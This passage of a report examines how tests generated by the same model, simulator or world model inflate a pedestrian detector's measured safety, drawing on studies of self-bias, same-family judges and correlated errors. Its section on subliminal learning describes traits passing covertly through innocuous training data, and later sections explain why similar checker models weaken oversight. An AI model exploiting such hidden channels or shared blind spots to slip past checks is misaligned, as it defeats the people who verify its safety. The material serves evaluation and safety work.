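Shared difficulty is probably the larger concern, because a model that misses a low, dark shape in the training images is likely to miss it in the test images too. In tests of code, a correct program can supply the answer for any input, but no formula gives the right label for a photograph. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out that a checker consulting an independent source adds different evidence even if it uses the same model. For a photograph of a real street, that source could be a lidar measurement taken at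 the same moment, which might show a solid object where the model detected only shadow.

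## Experiments in which a model is scored on test data it generated

Several research groups have measured how much higher a language model scores on a test that it wrote, labelled or marked itself. Most of these experiments use text, because a model can then write the question, supply the answer and mark the result.

### Writing a translation test and judging the answers

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, separated the effect of writing the test from the effect of judging the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated passages into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. In one condition, each model wrote 200 passages per language, and an unrelated program for estimating translation quality scored the translations. In another, people wrote the passages and the models judged the translations. In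 a third, the same model wrote the passages and judged the translations.

Each test ranks the three models from first to third. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the difference between a model's average rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two models' tests. The table shows how many places each model gained on its own test.

| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
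|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the passages only | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| Judges only, on passages by people | 0.302 | 0.443 | 0.303 |
| Writes the passages and judges | 0.261 | 0.294 | 0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the effects of writing and judging compound, because all three models gained more from doing both than from writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT, judging alone gave a larger advantage than doing both. The passages differed between those conditions, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that the two effects simply add up.

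Each model ranked first on the benchmark it both wrote and judged. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own benchmark, but it came last on Gemini's (1.56) and GPT's (1.78). The comparison includes no human ranking of the same translations, so it shows that each benchmark favoured the model that made it, but not which benchmark's ranking was right.

### Why instructions to be diverse were not enough

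The prompts specified a randomly chosen topic, style and length for every passage, but each model's passages still resembled its own passages on other topics more than they resembled the other models' passages. On a 100-point measure of shared character sequences, GPT's Bemba passages scored 37.8 against each other and about 32 against the other models' passages. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model translates text in its own style more accurately and also judges the translation more favourably.

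Some of this "style" was a malfunction in which the text got stuck in a loop, as happened in 22.3% of Gemini's passages. One Aymara passage about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation silently dropped the repetition and produced a tidy paragraph. Such repairs can explain only a little of the bias, because Gemini usually kept the repetition. It did so in 90% of its translations of looping Aymara passages, compared with 94% for the other two models.

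A second cause resembles the problem with expected answers in generated tests. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation along with each Bemba passage, the estimated error in translations of its passages fell from 8.49 to 2.73. It seems to have avoided passages it would translate poorly. Asking for the passage alone removes this cause, but the test data from each of the three models still favoured that model.

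To test whether variety would help, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 passages out of 200 that were least like the model's other passages with the 50 that were most alike. With the unrelated program as judge, Gemini's advantage fell from 0.240 places on the repetitive set to 0.170 on the varied one, and GPT's fell from 0.296 to 0.195. Claude's advantage of 0.205 became a disadvantage of 0.045. This was the largest change, although the study's text describes Claude's improvement as the most modest. When the model also judged, variety reduced Gemini's advantage by more, from 0.400 to 0.250, but had less effect on the other two. Claude's advantage fell from 0.685 to 0.600, and GPT's hardly changed.

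The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in a language they knew well. In translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, no model gained or lost more than 0.15 places. In a further experiment with open-ended questions, however, GPT's advantage was about 0.2 places in both English and Bemba.

### Wrong labels in self-made benchmarks

Translation has no single right answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied questions that do, in mathematics and language understanding. They first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, which allows for differences in difficulty between tests. Self-bias is then

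B(M) = relative score on M's own benchmark − relative score on a human-made benchmark

For example, if the reference models average 60% on both benchmarks, and M scores 72% on its own benchmark and 66% on the human one, its self-bias is 72/60 − 66/60 = 0.1. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a benchmark, was tested on all the others' benchmarks, and served as a reference model. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

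Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible sources. They measured the effect of language style by having each model paraphrase human-written questions. They measured the effect of the choice of questions by having another model, o3-mini, reword and answer the model's own questions in place of human experts. They measured the effect of wrong labels by keeping the human questions and using the model's answers as the labels. In mathematics the three effects were 0.021, 0.025 and 0.092. Wrong labels made up 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

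Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-labelling raises average scores. Let pᵢ(y) be the chance that model i gives answer y to a question. If model i both labels and answers the question, in separate attempts, the two answers agree with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², summed over all possible answers. For T models, the average of this figure exceeds the average agreement with labels from a randomly chosen model by

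(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

Like the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, this can't be negative. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model answers A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. It would score 20% against correct labels but 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%, against its own labels, because it usually makes the same mistake twice.

Their correction, called Silencer, has several models pool ideas for questions, paraphrase each other's wording and compare answers before choosing a label. It then combines the models' benchmarks, giving more weight to those that agree with the combined result. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the improvement came from combining the benchmarks. In one mathematics experiment, the changes to individual questions and labels reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to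 0.100. Combining the benchmarks then reduced it to 0.022 without the weights and 0.014 with them. Label accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Some models scored lower on generated benchmarks than on human-made ones, including DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B in both subjects. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, saying that these models had probably seen the public human-made benchmarks in training, which inflated their scores on them. A detection method flagged the same models, but it works by finding models that score higher on the human-made benchmark than their results on synthetic ones would predict, which is largely the same pattern. If this explanation is right, a human-made test can also overstate performance once it has been public for long enough.

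### Students judged by their teacher

In these two studies, the model under test also wrote the test. A safety case concerns a separate component that learned from the generating model's output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined a setup closer to this one. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained small "student" models on each set of answers. Pairs of students then answered questions from two public benchmarks, and the three original models judged which student had done better.

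The preference leakage score measures how far a judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50%, and the win rate under GPT-4o is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges, each calculated for the judge's own student. For students based on Mistral-7B, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score of zero means only that the two judges agreed about the students, and they could still share a preference.

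Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same developer but a different series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the preference can pass through an intermediate model almost undiminished. The last row is harder to interpret because its judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A weaker judge chooses less consistently, which could also lower the score.

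The bias grew with the share of generated text in the training data, and the experiments found no safe threshold. It was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a simple classifier identified the student correctly 82.4% of the time, so the teachers' data had a detectable effect on the answers. In a later run, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style reduced the GPT-Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

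A more recent study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), did not find this effect. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 exchanges in which a coach advises a dental hygiene student, then trained two small models on up to 3,800 of them and tested both on the other 200. Five LLM judges marked the results, and none met the criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one of the small models 0.88 for correctness, while GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.73 and a Granite judge gave it 0.95.

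This design closely resembles the pedestrian example, since one model generated both the training and test data. Comparing the judges could not reveal a mistake in that data, because all five judges marked correctness against Claude's reference answers, which no dental expert had checked. If Claude was wrong about gum disease, the small models would have learned the error, and even an unrelated judge might have marked it as correct.

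### Judges and models of the same family

A judge model's bias towards its own family is difficult to measure because that family's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. In 9,312 judgements by Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, support for an answer was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the answer. No judge marked its own answers, and allowing for human opinions of quality did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

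Other results vary with the models and the task. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did, but that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no general increase in relevance scores when a model from the judge's family had rewritten the text. Using a judge from a different model family is therefore a sensible precaution, but the size of the benefit is hard to predict.

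### Preferences passed through unrelated data

Generated data can also pass on a model's traits even if a reader would find no sign of them in the data. In the standard experiment on "subliminal learning", researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. If the teacher and student started from the same base model, the student may name the cat as its favourite animal.

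In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) considered the effect fragile. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original model's parameters unchanged. The preference disappeared when they trained all the parameters (full training), and generally faded when the model's opening instructions differed between training and testing. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agreed that full training rarely passes on the trait, but disputed that LoRA itself is the cause. With 25,800 sequences, students with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full training. The effect was also stronger with more data and with penalties that limit how far training can change the model. Transfer between different base models was weak.

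Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar effect in models that process images. They trained a teacher to prefer pictures of one animal, then had it count geometric shapes and write numbers within a range set by the count. Students trained on those numbers chose that animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. Hatami and colleagues advise testing students after training, because inspecting the training data may not be enough.

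A test on held-out number sequences from the cat-loving teacher would measure how well the student continues sequences, and the student could pass without anyone noticing that it had picked up the preference for cats. The risk of a pedestrian detector picking up a trait this way is probably small unless the carmaker adapts the detector from the same base model as the generator. These experiments also transferred preferences, and a tendency to overlook kneeling people may not transfer the same way.

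### Which results apply to a separate component

A model tested on data it generated automatically shares the generator's weaknesses, but a separate component has to learn them from the data. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) shows that this can happen through ordinary training. The search model Contriever strongly favoured human-written passages after training on human text (+96.4 on a relative measure), but favoured AI-written ones after training on an AI-generated version of the same collection (−49.7).

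The finding about wrong labels therefore applies if the errors are consistent enough for the detector to learn. For example, if the generating model leaves most kneeling people unlabelled, the detector can learn to miss them, and the test will raise its score by counting those misses as correct. If the model instead leaves one pedestrian in ten unlabelled at random, the detector will probably still learn to find nearly everyone, and the test will lower its score by counting some correct detections as false alarms.

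The finding that models avoid inputs they can't answer also applies to a detector, because the same inputs may be missing from both training and test data. The preference for a familiar writing style mostly doesn't apply, because a detector draws boxes and a program compares them with the labels. Style could still matter if a model reads a written account of the failed tests and decides which to dismiss.

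Silencer's success in removing self-bias has limited relevance to a safety case, which depends on the absolute detection rate. Silencer measures self-bias with a relative score, which cancels any error that helps every model equally. If all the generators left kneeling people unlabelled, every detector trained on such labels could score too well, and none would appear biased.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared search systems' scores under human relevance labels with their scores under GPT-4's. Some of the systems were built on GPT and some were not. In the paper's statistical model, switching to GPT-4's labels raised scores by a baseline of 0.207 on one measure that runs from 0 to 1, and by 0.069 on another. GPT-based systems gained a further 0.032 on the second measure, but their additional gain on the first was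 not statistically significant. The order of the systems changed less than their scores. The study used one small collection of 82 queries, but it suggests that a carmaker could use generated tests to choose the better of two detectors and still report a detection rate that is too high.

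## Images and driving scenes from one simulator or generator

Experiments with text can only suggest what would happen to a pedestrian detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), a published safety case, is much closer to the carmaker's position. It applies AMLAS to a detector whose training images, test images and labels all came from one simulator.

### A safety case built inside one simulator

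The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. SMIRK runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator that renders scenes from a catalogue of objects. People scripted every scene and the simulator determined what it looked like, with no generative model involved.

SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road on a clear day, with no traffic and at most one pedestrian. The requirements cover only upright people, and Borg and colleagues state that it is not designed for anyone sitting or lying on the road. SMIRK therefore has much the same gap as the carmaker's detector, but readers of its safety case can see the gap and object to it.

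To make the images, the team took eight human figures from the catalogue and scripted 616 scenarios for each, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance from the car. Another 100 scenarios showed simple shapes, such as cones, crossing the road. The simulator also produced the labels, since it records which pixels belong to each figure.

The team divided the data by human figure because a random split would have put nearly identical images in both the training and test data. The developers trained the model on images of two men and a woman and used another man and woman for internal tests. The verification data showed a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The company Semcon and the research institute RISE developed the model, while engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in development.

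This separation is stricter than EASA's "no common data point", but both sides still had the same road, sunlight, simulated camera and style of drawing people.

The component met every requirement on 208,884 verification images. By the team's measure, it correctly detected a pedestrian in 94.4% of images within 80 metres, against a required 93%. Holding back whole pedestrian figures also revealed a weakness, which shows that variety within one simulator can expose real faults. SMIRK's anomaly detector prevents false alarms by rejecting images unlike the training data. It raised the number of missed pedestrians only from 191 to 212 on the internal test data, but from 4,255 to 7,017 on the verification data. The published breakdown implies that 2,546 of those 2,762 extra misses were images of the construction worker.

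But the catalogue limits that variety. All its construction workers are men and all its children are boys, so the team could not have held back a female construction worker or a girl.

Borg and colleagues claim that the safety case is complete, but only for SMIRK in its simulator. They had not systematically analysed how it would carry over to a real vehicle, and they expected the parts on data and deployment to change most. Within that limit, the common source of images is not a flaw, because SMIRK only has to work in the simulator and the test images therefore come from its true operating domain. EASA similarly allows a surrogate model to be trained on the model it imitates. This justification would not apply to a carmaker that used the same method for a real street.

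### The same tests in two simulators

In an earlier paper, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) examined how far a test result depends on the simulator. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians ahead. They built almost the same scene, a straight road with one person crossing from the right, in Pro-SiVIC and a competing simulator, PreScan. They removed the buildings and shadows from the PreScan version to make the two easier to match.

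A search program then looked for dangerous situations by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point. It ran 40 times in each simulator, and each run lasted 150 minutes and produced ten scenarios. All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or a near miss. The researchers counted a scenario as a safety violation if PeVi had also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then reran every scenario in the other simulator.

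| | Found in PreScan, repeated in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, repeated in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations at first | 229 | 236 |
| Still a violation | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer a collision or near miss | 106 | 24 |
| Scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian at first | 171 | 164 |
| Became a violation | 38 (22%) | 0 |

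Two-thirds of the violations found in PreScan disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. In most of these cases the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other, so the difference came from the simulation of movement, not PeVi's vision. The 38 scenarios in the last row matter more for safety, because PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed it in Pro-SiVIC. A company that tested only in PreScan would have recorded a successful detection in each of them.

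The two simulators also suggested different explanations for the failures. The only pattern Borg and colleagues found in both was that PeVi failed when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

These percentages don't estimate how often the simulators would disagree in ordinary driving, because the search targeted extreme cases. A technical fault also made PeVi lose about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, though the researchers ran each scenario 20 times to compensate. They didn't test a real car, so nobody knows which simulator was right. Still, the simulators disagreed even though the scene was very simple and people had worked hard to make the two versions alike. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator.

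### Combining two simulators

If two simulators disagree, it might help to combine their results. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such a pair "digital siblings". They tested three lane-keeping neural networks in BeamNG and Udacity, two simulators that model physics differently, to predict failures in a digital twin. The twin was a software replica of a particular electric car at one-sixteenth scale. The evidence about the physical car is indirect, because it depends on an earlier study that found the networks' steering in the twin statistically indistinguishable from their steering in the car.

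A search program generated 10,260 roads across the two simulators. The researchers grouped the roads by features such as the number of bends and the sharpest curve, then ran each simulator's roads in the other. For each group they multiplied the two failure probabilities, so the product is high only if the car tends to leave its lane in both simulators. They did all this twice for each network, once with ordinary simulated images and once with images another model had altered to look like real photographs.

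In four of the six cases, the combined figure correlated more strongly with failures in the twin than either simulator alone, and in one case it did worse than either. The average gain over the better simulator was small, with a correlation of 0.55 for the pair, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. Combining the simulators mainly protected against choosing the worse one, which a company can't identify without a digital twin. With the more realistic images, the pair's average correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

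In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran every new test in two simulators during the search itself, which then concentrated on tests that failed in both. They called a failure valid if it occurred in all three simulators in the study. On average, 70% of the failures found this way were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. More than half of the failures found with a single simulator therefore did not occur in all three.

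Both methods are designed to avoid false alarms. A safety checker would need to use them differently, treating a failure in either simulator as a reason to investigate. Suppose a car leaves a certain road every time in Udacity and never in BeamNG. Multiplying the two probabilities gives zero, so the failure drops out of the results. This saves engineers time if the fault is in Udacity, but the fault might be in BeamNG, and the car might leave the real road too. Agreement between the simulators is also weak evidence where both leave out the same thing.

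### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

Simulators like these draw objects that people have modelled by hand, whereas an image generator learns what things look like from photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, October 2026) examines how well a good score on a generator's images predicts a good score on real ones.

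They took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four recent image generators produced new pictures from the descriptions, so each generated picture had a real counterpart with roughly the same content. One generator was so slow that it produced only 1,000 pictures.

The researchers then deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on generated images with correct labels and real photographs with reversed labels. It misclassified 0.5% of generated test images and 99.25% of real ones. Odunlami and colleagues point out that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier, but it proves that a classifier can score nearly perfectly on generated images and still fail on nearly all real ones.

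They also trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images alone. These behaved much better, in that networks with fewer errors on a generator's test images usually had fewer errors on real photographs. The r² was as high as 0.92, where 1 would mean that one error rate is an exact linear function of the other.

Two earlier papers compared training on real images with training on images from diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) used 1.2 million images of each kind. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) looked for the cause of the gap in results between the two.

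| Study | Training images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odunlami and colleagues, deliberately bad classifier | Generated, plus real ones with reversed labels | 0.5% error on generated images, 99.25% on real ones |
| Odunlami and colleagues, 90 ordinary networks | Generated only | Errors on generated and real images correlate, with r² up to 0.92 |
| *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* | 1.2 million generated, 1.2 million real, or both | Generated images alone gave lower accuracy than real ones. Adding them to the real ones raised it |
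| *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* | Generated only | Lower accuracy than with real images. Generated images are also easier to classify |

The two error rates can be highly correlated but far apart. If every network made five times as many errors on real photographs as on generated ones, r² would be 1. As with the search systems, generated images can help to choose between two detectors but not to state a detection rate.

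It would be especially useful to the carmaker to train the detector on one generator's images and test it on another's. The test would be easy to run, and if errors rose sharply on the second generator's images, the carmaker would have a warning that the detector depends on peculiarities of the first. Odunlami and colleagues had suitable images from four generators, but their main results don't include this test. The nearest evidence so far comes from the hand-built simulators, where changing the simulator often changed the result.

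### Why more generated images cannot close the gap

Odunlami and colleagues also give a mathematical account. They divide the real world into a part that the generator can produce and a part to which it gives zero probability. The error rate on real images is then a sum:

error on real images = error on the covered part + error on the uncovered part

Training on generated images can reduce a model's error on the inputs the generator covers, and testing on generated images can measure that error. A sufficiently flexible model could still do anything on the inputs the generator doesn't cover, and even an infinite number of generated images would not reveal it. The earlier calculation with 30,000 passed tests is a specific case of this problem.

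Greater realism doesn't necessarily help. Odunlami and colleagues show that generated images can be arbitrarily close to real ones, by a standard measure of distance, without improving the worst case. A generator could draw every street almost perfectly and still give each image a tiny feature that no photograph has. A model could then behave correctly on images with that feature and wrongly on those without it.

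The guarantee returns if the model can't change its answer abruptly between similar images. Suppose a model correctly classifies a generated image and is far from changing its mind. It will then also be right about every real image within a certain distance, provided that the true answer doesn't change abruptly either. Let U be the set of all images that are close enough to some correctly classified generated image. Then

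error on real images − lowest achievable error ≤ P(a real image lies outside U)

For the pedestrian detector, an image of a person crouching to tie a shoe might be similar enough to one of a person kneeling beside a car to bring the second image inside U. U would be difficult to calculate for a large network, because tiny changes to an image can sometimes change the network's output completely. Still, the formula explains why a detector trained on generated images often works on real ones, and why nobody should rely on this without testing the detector on real images.

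### Omitted conditions and rendering artefacts

A single source can mislead the carmaker by leaving something out or by putting something in.

Image generators tend to omit unusual cases, such as kneeling people, because they favour typical images. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* attributes the lower accuracy of models trained on generated images to a lack of information far from the "modes", the most typical kinds of image. This would also explain why generated images are easier to classify. A test set of generated images would contain too few awkward postures, odd viewpoints and half-hidden figures, even if every label were correct.

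An artefact is an image feature that comes from the generator, not the street. Suppose the generator draws a faint bright edge around every person. The detector could learn to rely on the edge, because it is a more reliable sign of a person in the training images than a head or legs. The test images have the edge too, so the detection rate is 98%, but real people don't have the edge.

Generated images contain signs of their origin. According to *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), most classifiers can tell them from real images with over 98% accuracy, even where people can't. Odunlami and colleagues found nearly perfect separation for the four generators they tested. These results don't show that a detector trained for another purpose relies on those signs.

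SMIRK provides a clearer example of a misleading shortcut. Its simulated road contains only what somebody puts there, and at first that was only people. A detector could do well there by treating any object on the road as a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the model could distinguish people from simple shapes. Even then it mistook some cones and pyramids for people, and the anomaly detector had to reject them. Images of real country roads would have included signposts, animals and bushes, so the model would have learned this difference without anybody planning it.

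A modest set of real photographs can give good protection against artefacts but very little against rare omissions. An artefact is missing from every real photograph, so its effect should appear quickly. If the detection rate fell from 98% to 90% on real streets, 200 photographs of pedestrians would produce about 20 misses instead of four. An omission affects only the kinds of people the generator left out. If one pedestrian in 200 is kneeling, the same 200 photographs would include about one kneeling person, and a single extra miss would look like chance.

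A second generator would probably help with artefacts too, unless both generators leave the same traces. It would help with omissions only if it produced different scenes from the first.

### Driving world models that supply both training and test scenes

Developers of driving systems now use world models, which generate a street scene and continue it according to what the car does. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists three uses: training a driving model inside the generated world, testing it there, and adding new scenes to recorded training data. One world model can serve all three. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a two-billion-parameter world model for data generation and interactive simulation.

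The British company Wayve has said openly that simulation serves both training and testing. *GAIA-2* (2025), its report on a world model, describes realistic simulation as a requirement for developing, training and evaluating driving systems. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, quoted Wayve's chief scientist, Jamie Shotton, as saying the company wanted "richer, more challenging test and training environments".

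GAIA-2 can also build scenes from a driving model's internal representation of a street, so the test could share the driving model's blind spots. If the driving model represents a kneeling person as part of a parked car, a scene built from that representation may show only a car.

Autonomous Vehicle International reported in December 2025 that, according to Wayve, early studies of the next version, GAIA-3, produced results that closely mirrored real driving. EVMagz described these as internal tests in which simulated performance matched real driving more closely. Neither report gives a figure for the match. Both say the share of synthetic tests rejected has fallen about fivefold. It matters who rejects a test and why, because it is easy to dismiss a failed test by calling the image unrealistic.

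*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that generates driving scenes for simulation. Its developers trained the same network further to predict where a car should go, to find out whether what it had learned about generating video was also useful for driving. They compared the resulting driving model with another NVIDIA model in AlpaSim, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next. A company could therefore derive both a driving model and simulated scenes from one trained network, and what they share from that network could give them the same blind spots.

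Waymo built its 2026 world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo contrasts this with simulators that learn only from a fleet's own recordings and so can't go far beyond what the fleet has met. The videos add real diversity because they include events that no Waymo car has seen. But the simulator is not fully separate from the driving system it tests. Waymo said in 2025 that it used Gemini, another Google model, to train part of the model behind its Driver. Gemini and Genie 3 may have learned from some of the same material. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, which it considers the most realistic method because each scene starts from something that happened.

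The announcement of the world model describes no comparison between simulated and real drives, but the 2025 account does describe how real events enter the process. The Critic, Waymo's evaluation model, flags poor driving in records of real journeys. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, tests the improved Driver in the Simulator and uses the Critic to verify the result. A company-wide safety review comes before any release. In this loop, real driving can therefore correct the simulation only when the Critic flags a problem. If the car passed close to a kneeling person whom neither the Driver nor the Critic detected, the event might never be flagged.

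Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, makes the most specific proposal for a real-world check. It argues that the most direct way to measure realism is to have a vehicle drive the same scenario in simulation and in reality, then compare what it does. Comparing overall statistics, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard, is less informative because two sets of journeys could include the same number of hard stops for different reasons. A matched pair of drives would show whether the vehicle stops for the same person at the same moment.

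There is no accepted standard for such a check. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a technical review, warns that a world model can look plausible and score well while missing rare interactions and unusual road users.

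### The case for simulated tests

EASA prefers real test data, but real data also have gaps. A fleet might drive for months without filming anyone changing a wheel in fog. *World Models* (2026), another survey, identifies the scarcity of dangerous and unusual events in road data as a primary reason for using world models in driving. Some of these events are also too dangerous to stage. In one simulated SMIRK test, a woman started 20 metres from the car and ran towards it while it approached at 16 metres per second. SMIRK detected her at the first opportunity and braked, but the car hit her at almost full speed. The test revealed a limit of the system that no one could have safely tested with a volunteer.

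Simulation also allows controlled comparisons. An engineer can keep the street, light and traffic the same and change only a person's posture. If the detector finds the person when they stand but misses them when they kneel, it is fairly clear that posture is the cause. In road footage, a kneeling person would usually differ from a standing one in many other ways.

This is a strong case for using simulation to look for failures. Engineers can check a simulated failure with photographs, a dummy on a test track or a second simulator. Some of these failures will be false, as most of PeVi's violations in PreScan were when checked in Pro-SiVIC. Investigating them takes time but doesn't put anyone at risk. A simulated pass, however, is evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulated scene resembles the real one in the features the component relies on, and using the same generator twice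 can't establish that.

Simulators are hardest to check against reality on the rarest scenes. Waabi can check a simulated pedestrian crossing with a matched drive, because a real vehicle can drive the same route. Nobody can arrange a matched drive through a tornado or past an escaped elephant, two of the scenes in Waymo's announcement. For such scenes, developers have to assume that a simulator that is accurate on ordinary scenes remains accurate.

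A carmaker needs only an afternoon to photograph people changing a wheel at the roadside. It can then generate matching images and compare the detector's results on both sets. If the results agree, the carmaker has some reason to trust the generator with variations that are harder to photograph, such as the same scene in heavy snow or at night.

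## How alike the errors of different models are

A carmaker could license an AI model from another developer to do the checking. Whether that helps depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same inputs. Nobody seems to have measured this for pedestrian test scenes, but hundreds of models have answered the same public sets of questions, and several studies compare their wrong answers.

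### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three data sets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two came from public leaderboards of models' scores on multiple-choice questions, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. For the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé suited the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

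For each pair of models on the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The last three rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
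| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Choosing models from different developers slightly reduces how often they agree on wrong answers, but they still agree far more often than they would by choosing at random. On HELM, accuracy has about six times the effect of a shared developer, with more accurate models agreeing more often on wrong answers. This is awkward for a carmaker, which would naturally want the most accurate models for both building and testing.

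Models from different companies aren't necessarily different models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Even models that err independently can agree more often than the random rate, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 70% of the models that get it wrong choose one of them, while 15% choose each of the others. When both are wrong, two models that err independently would agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for such differences between questions. Some of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions, but it is hard to tell how much.

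### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would give the same answer. With four answer options and accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3.

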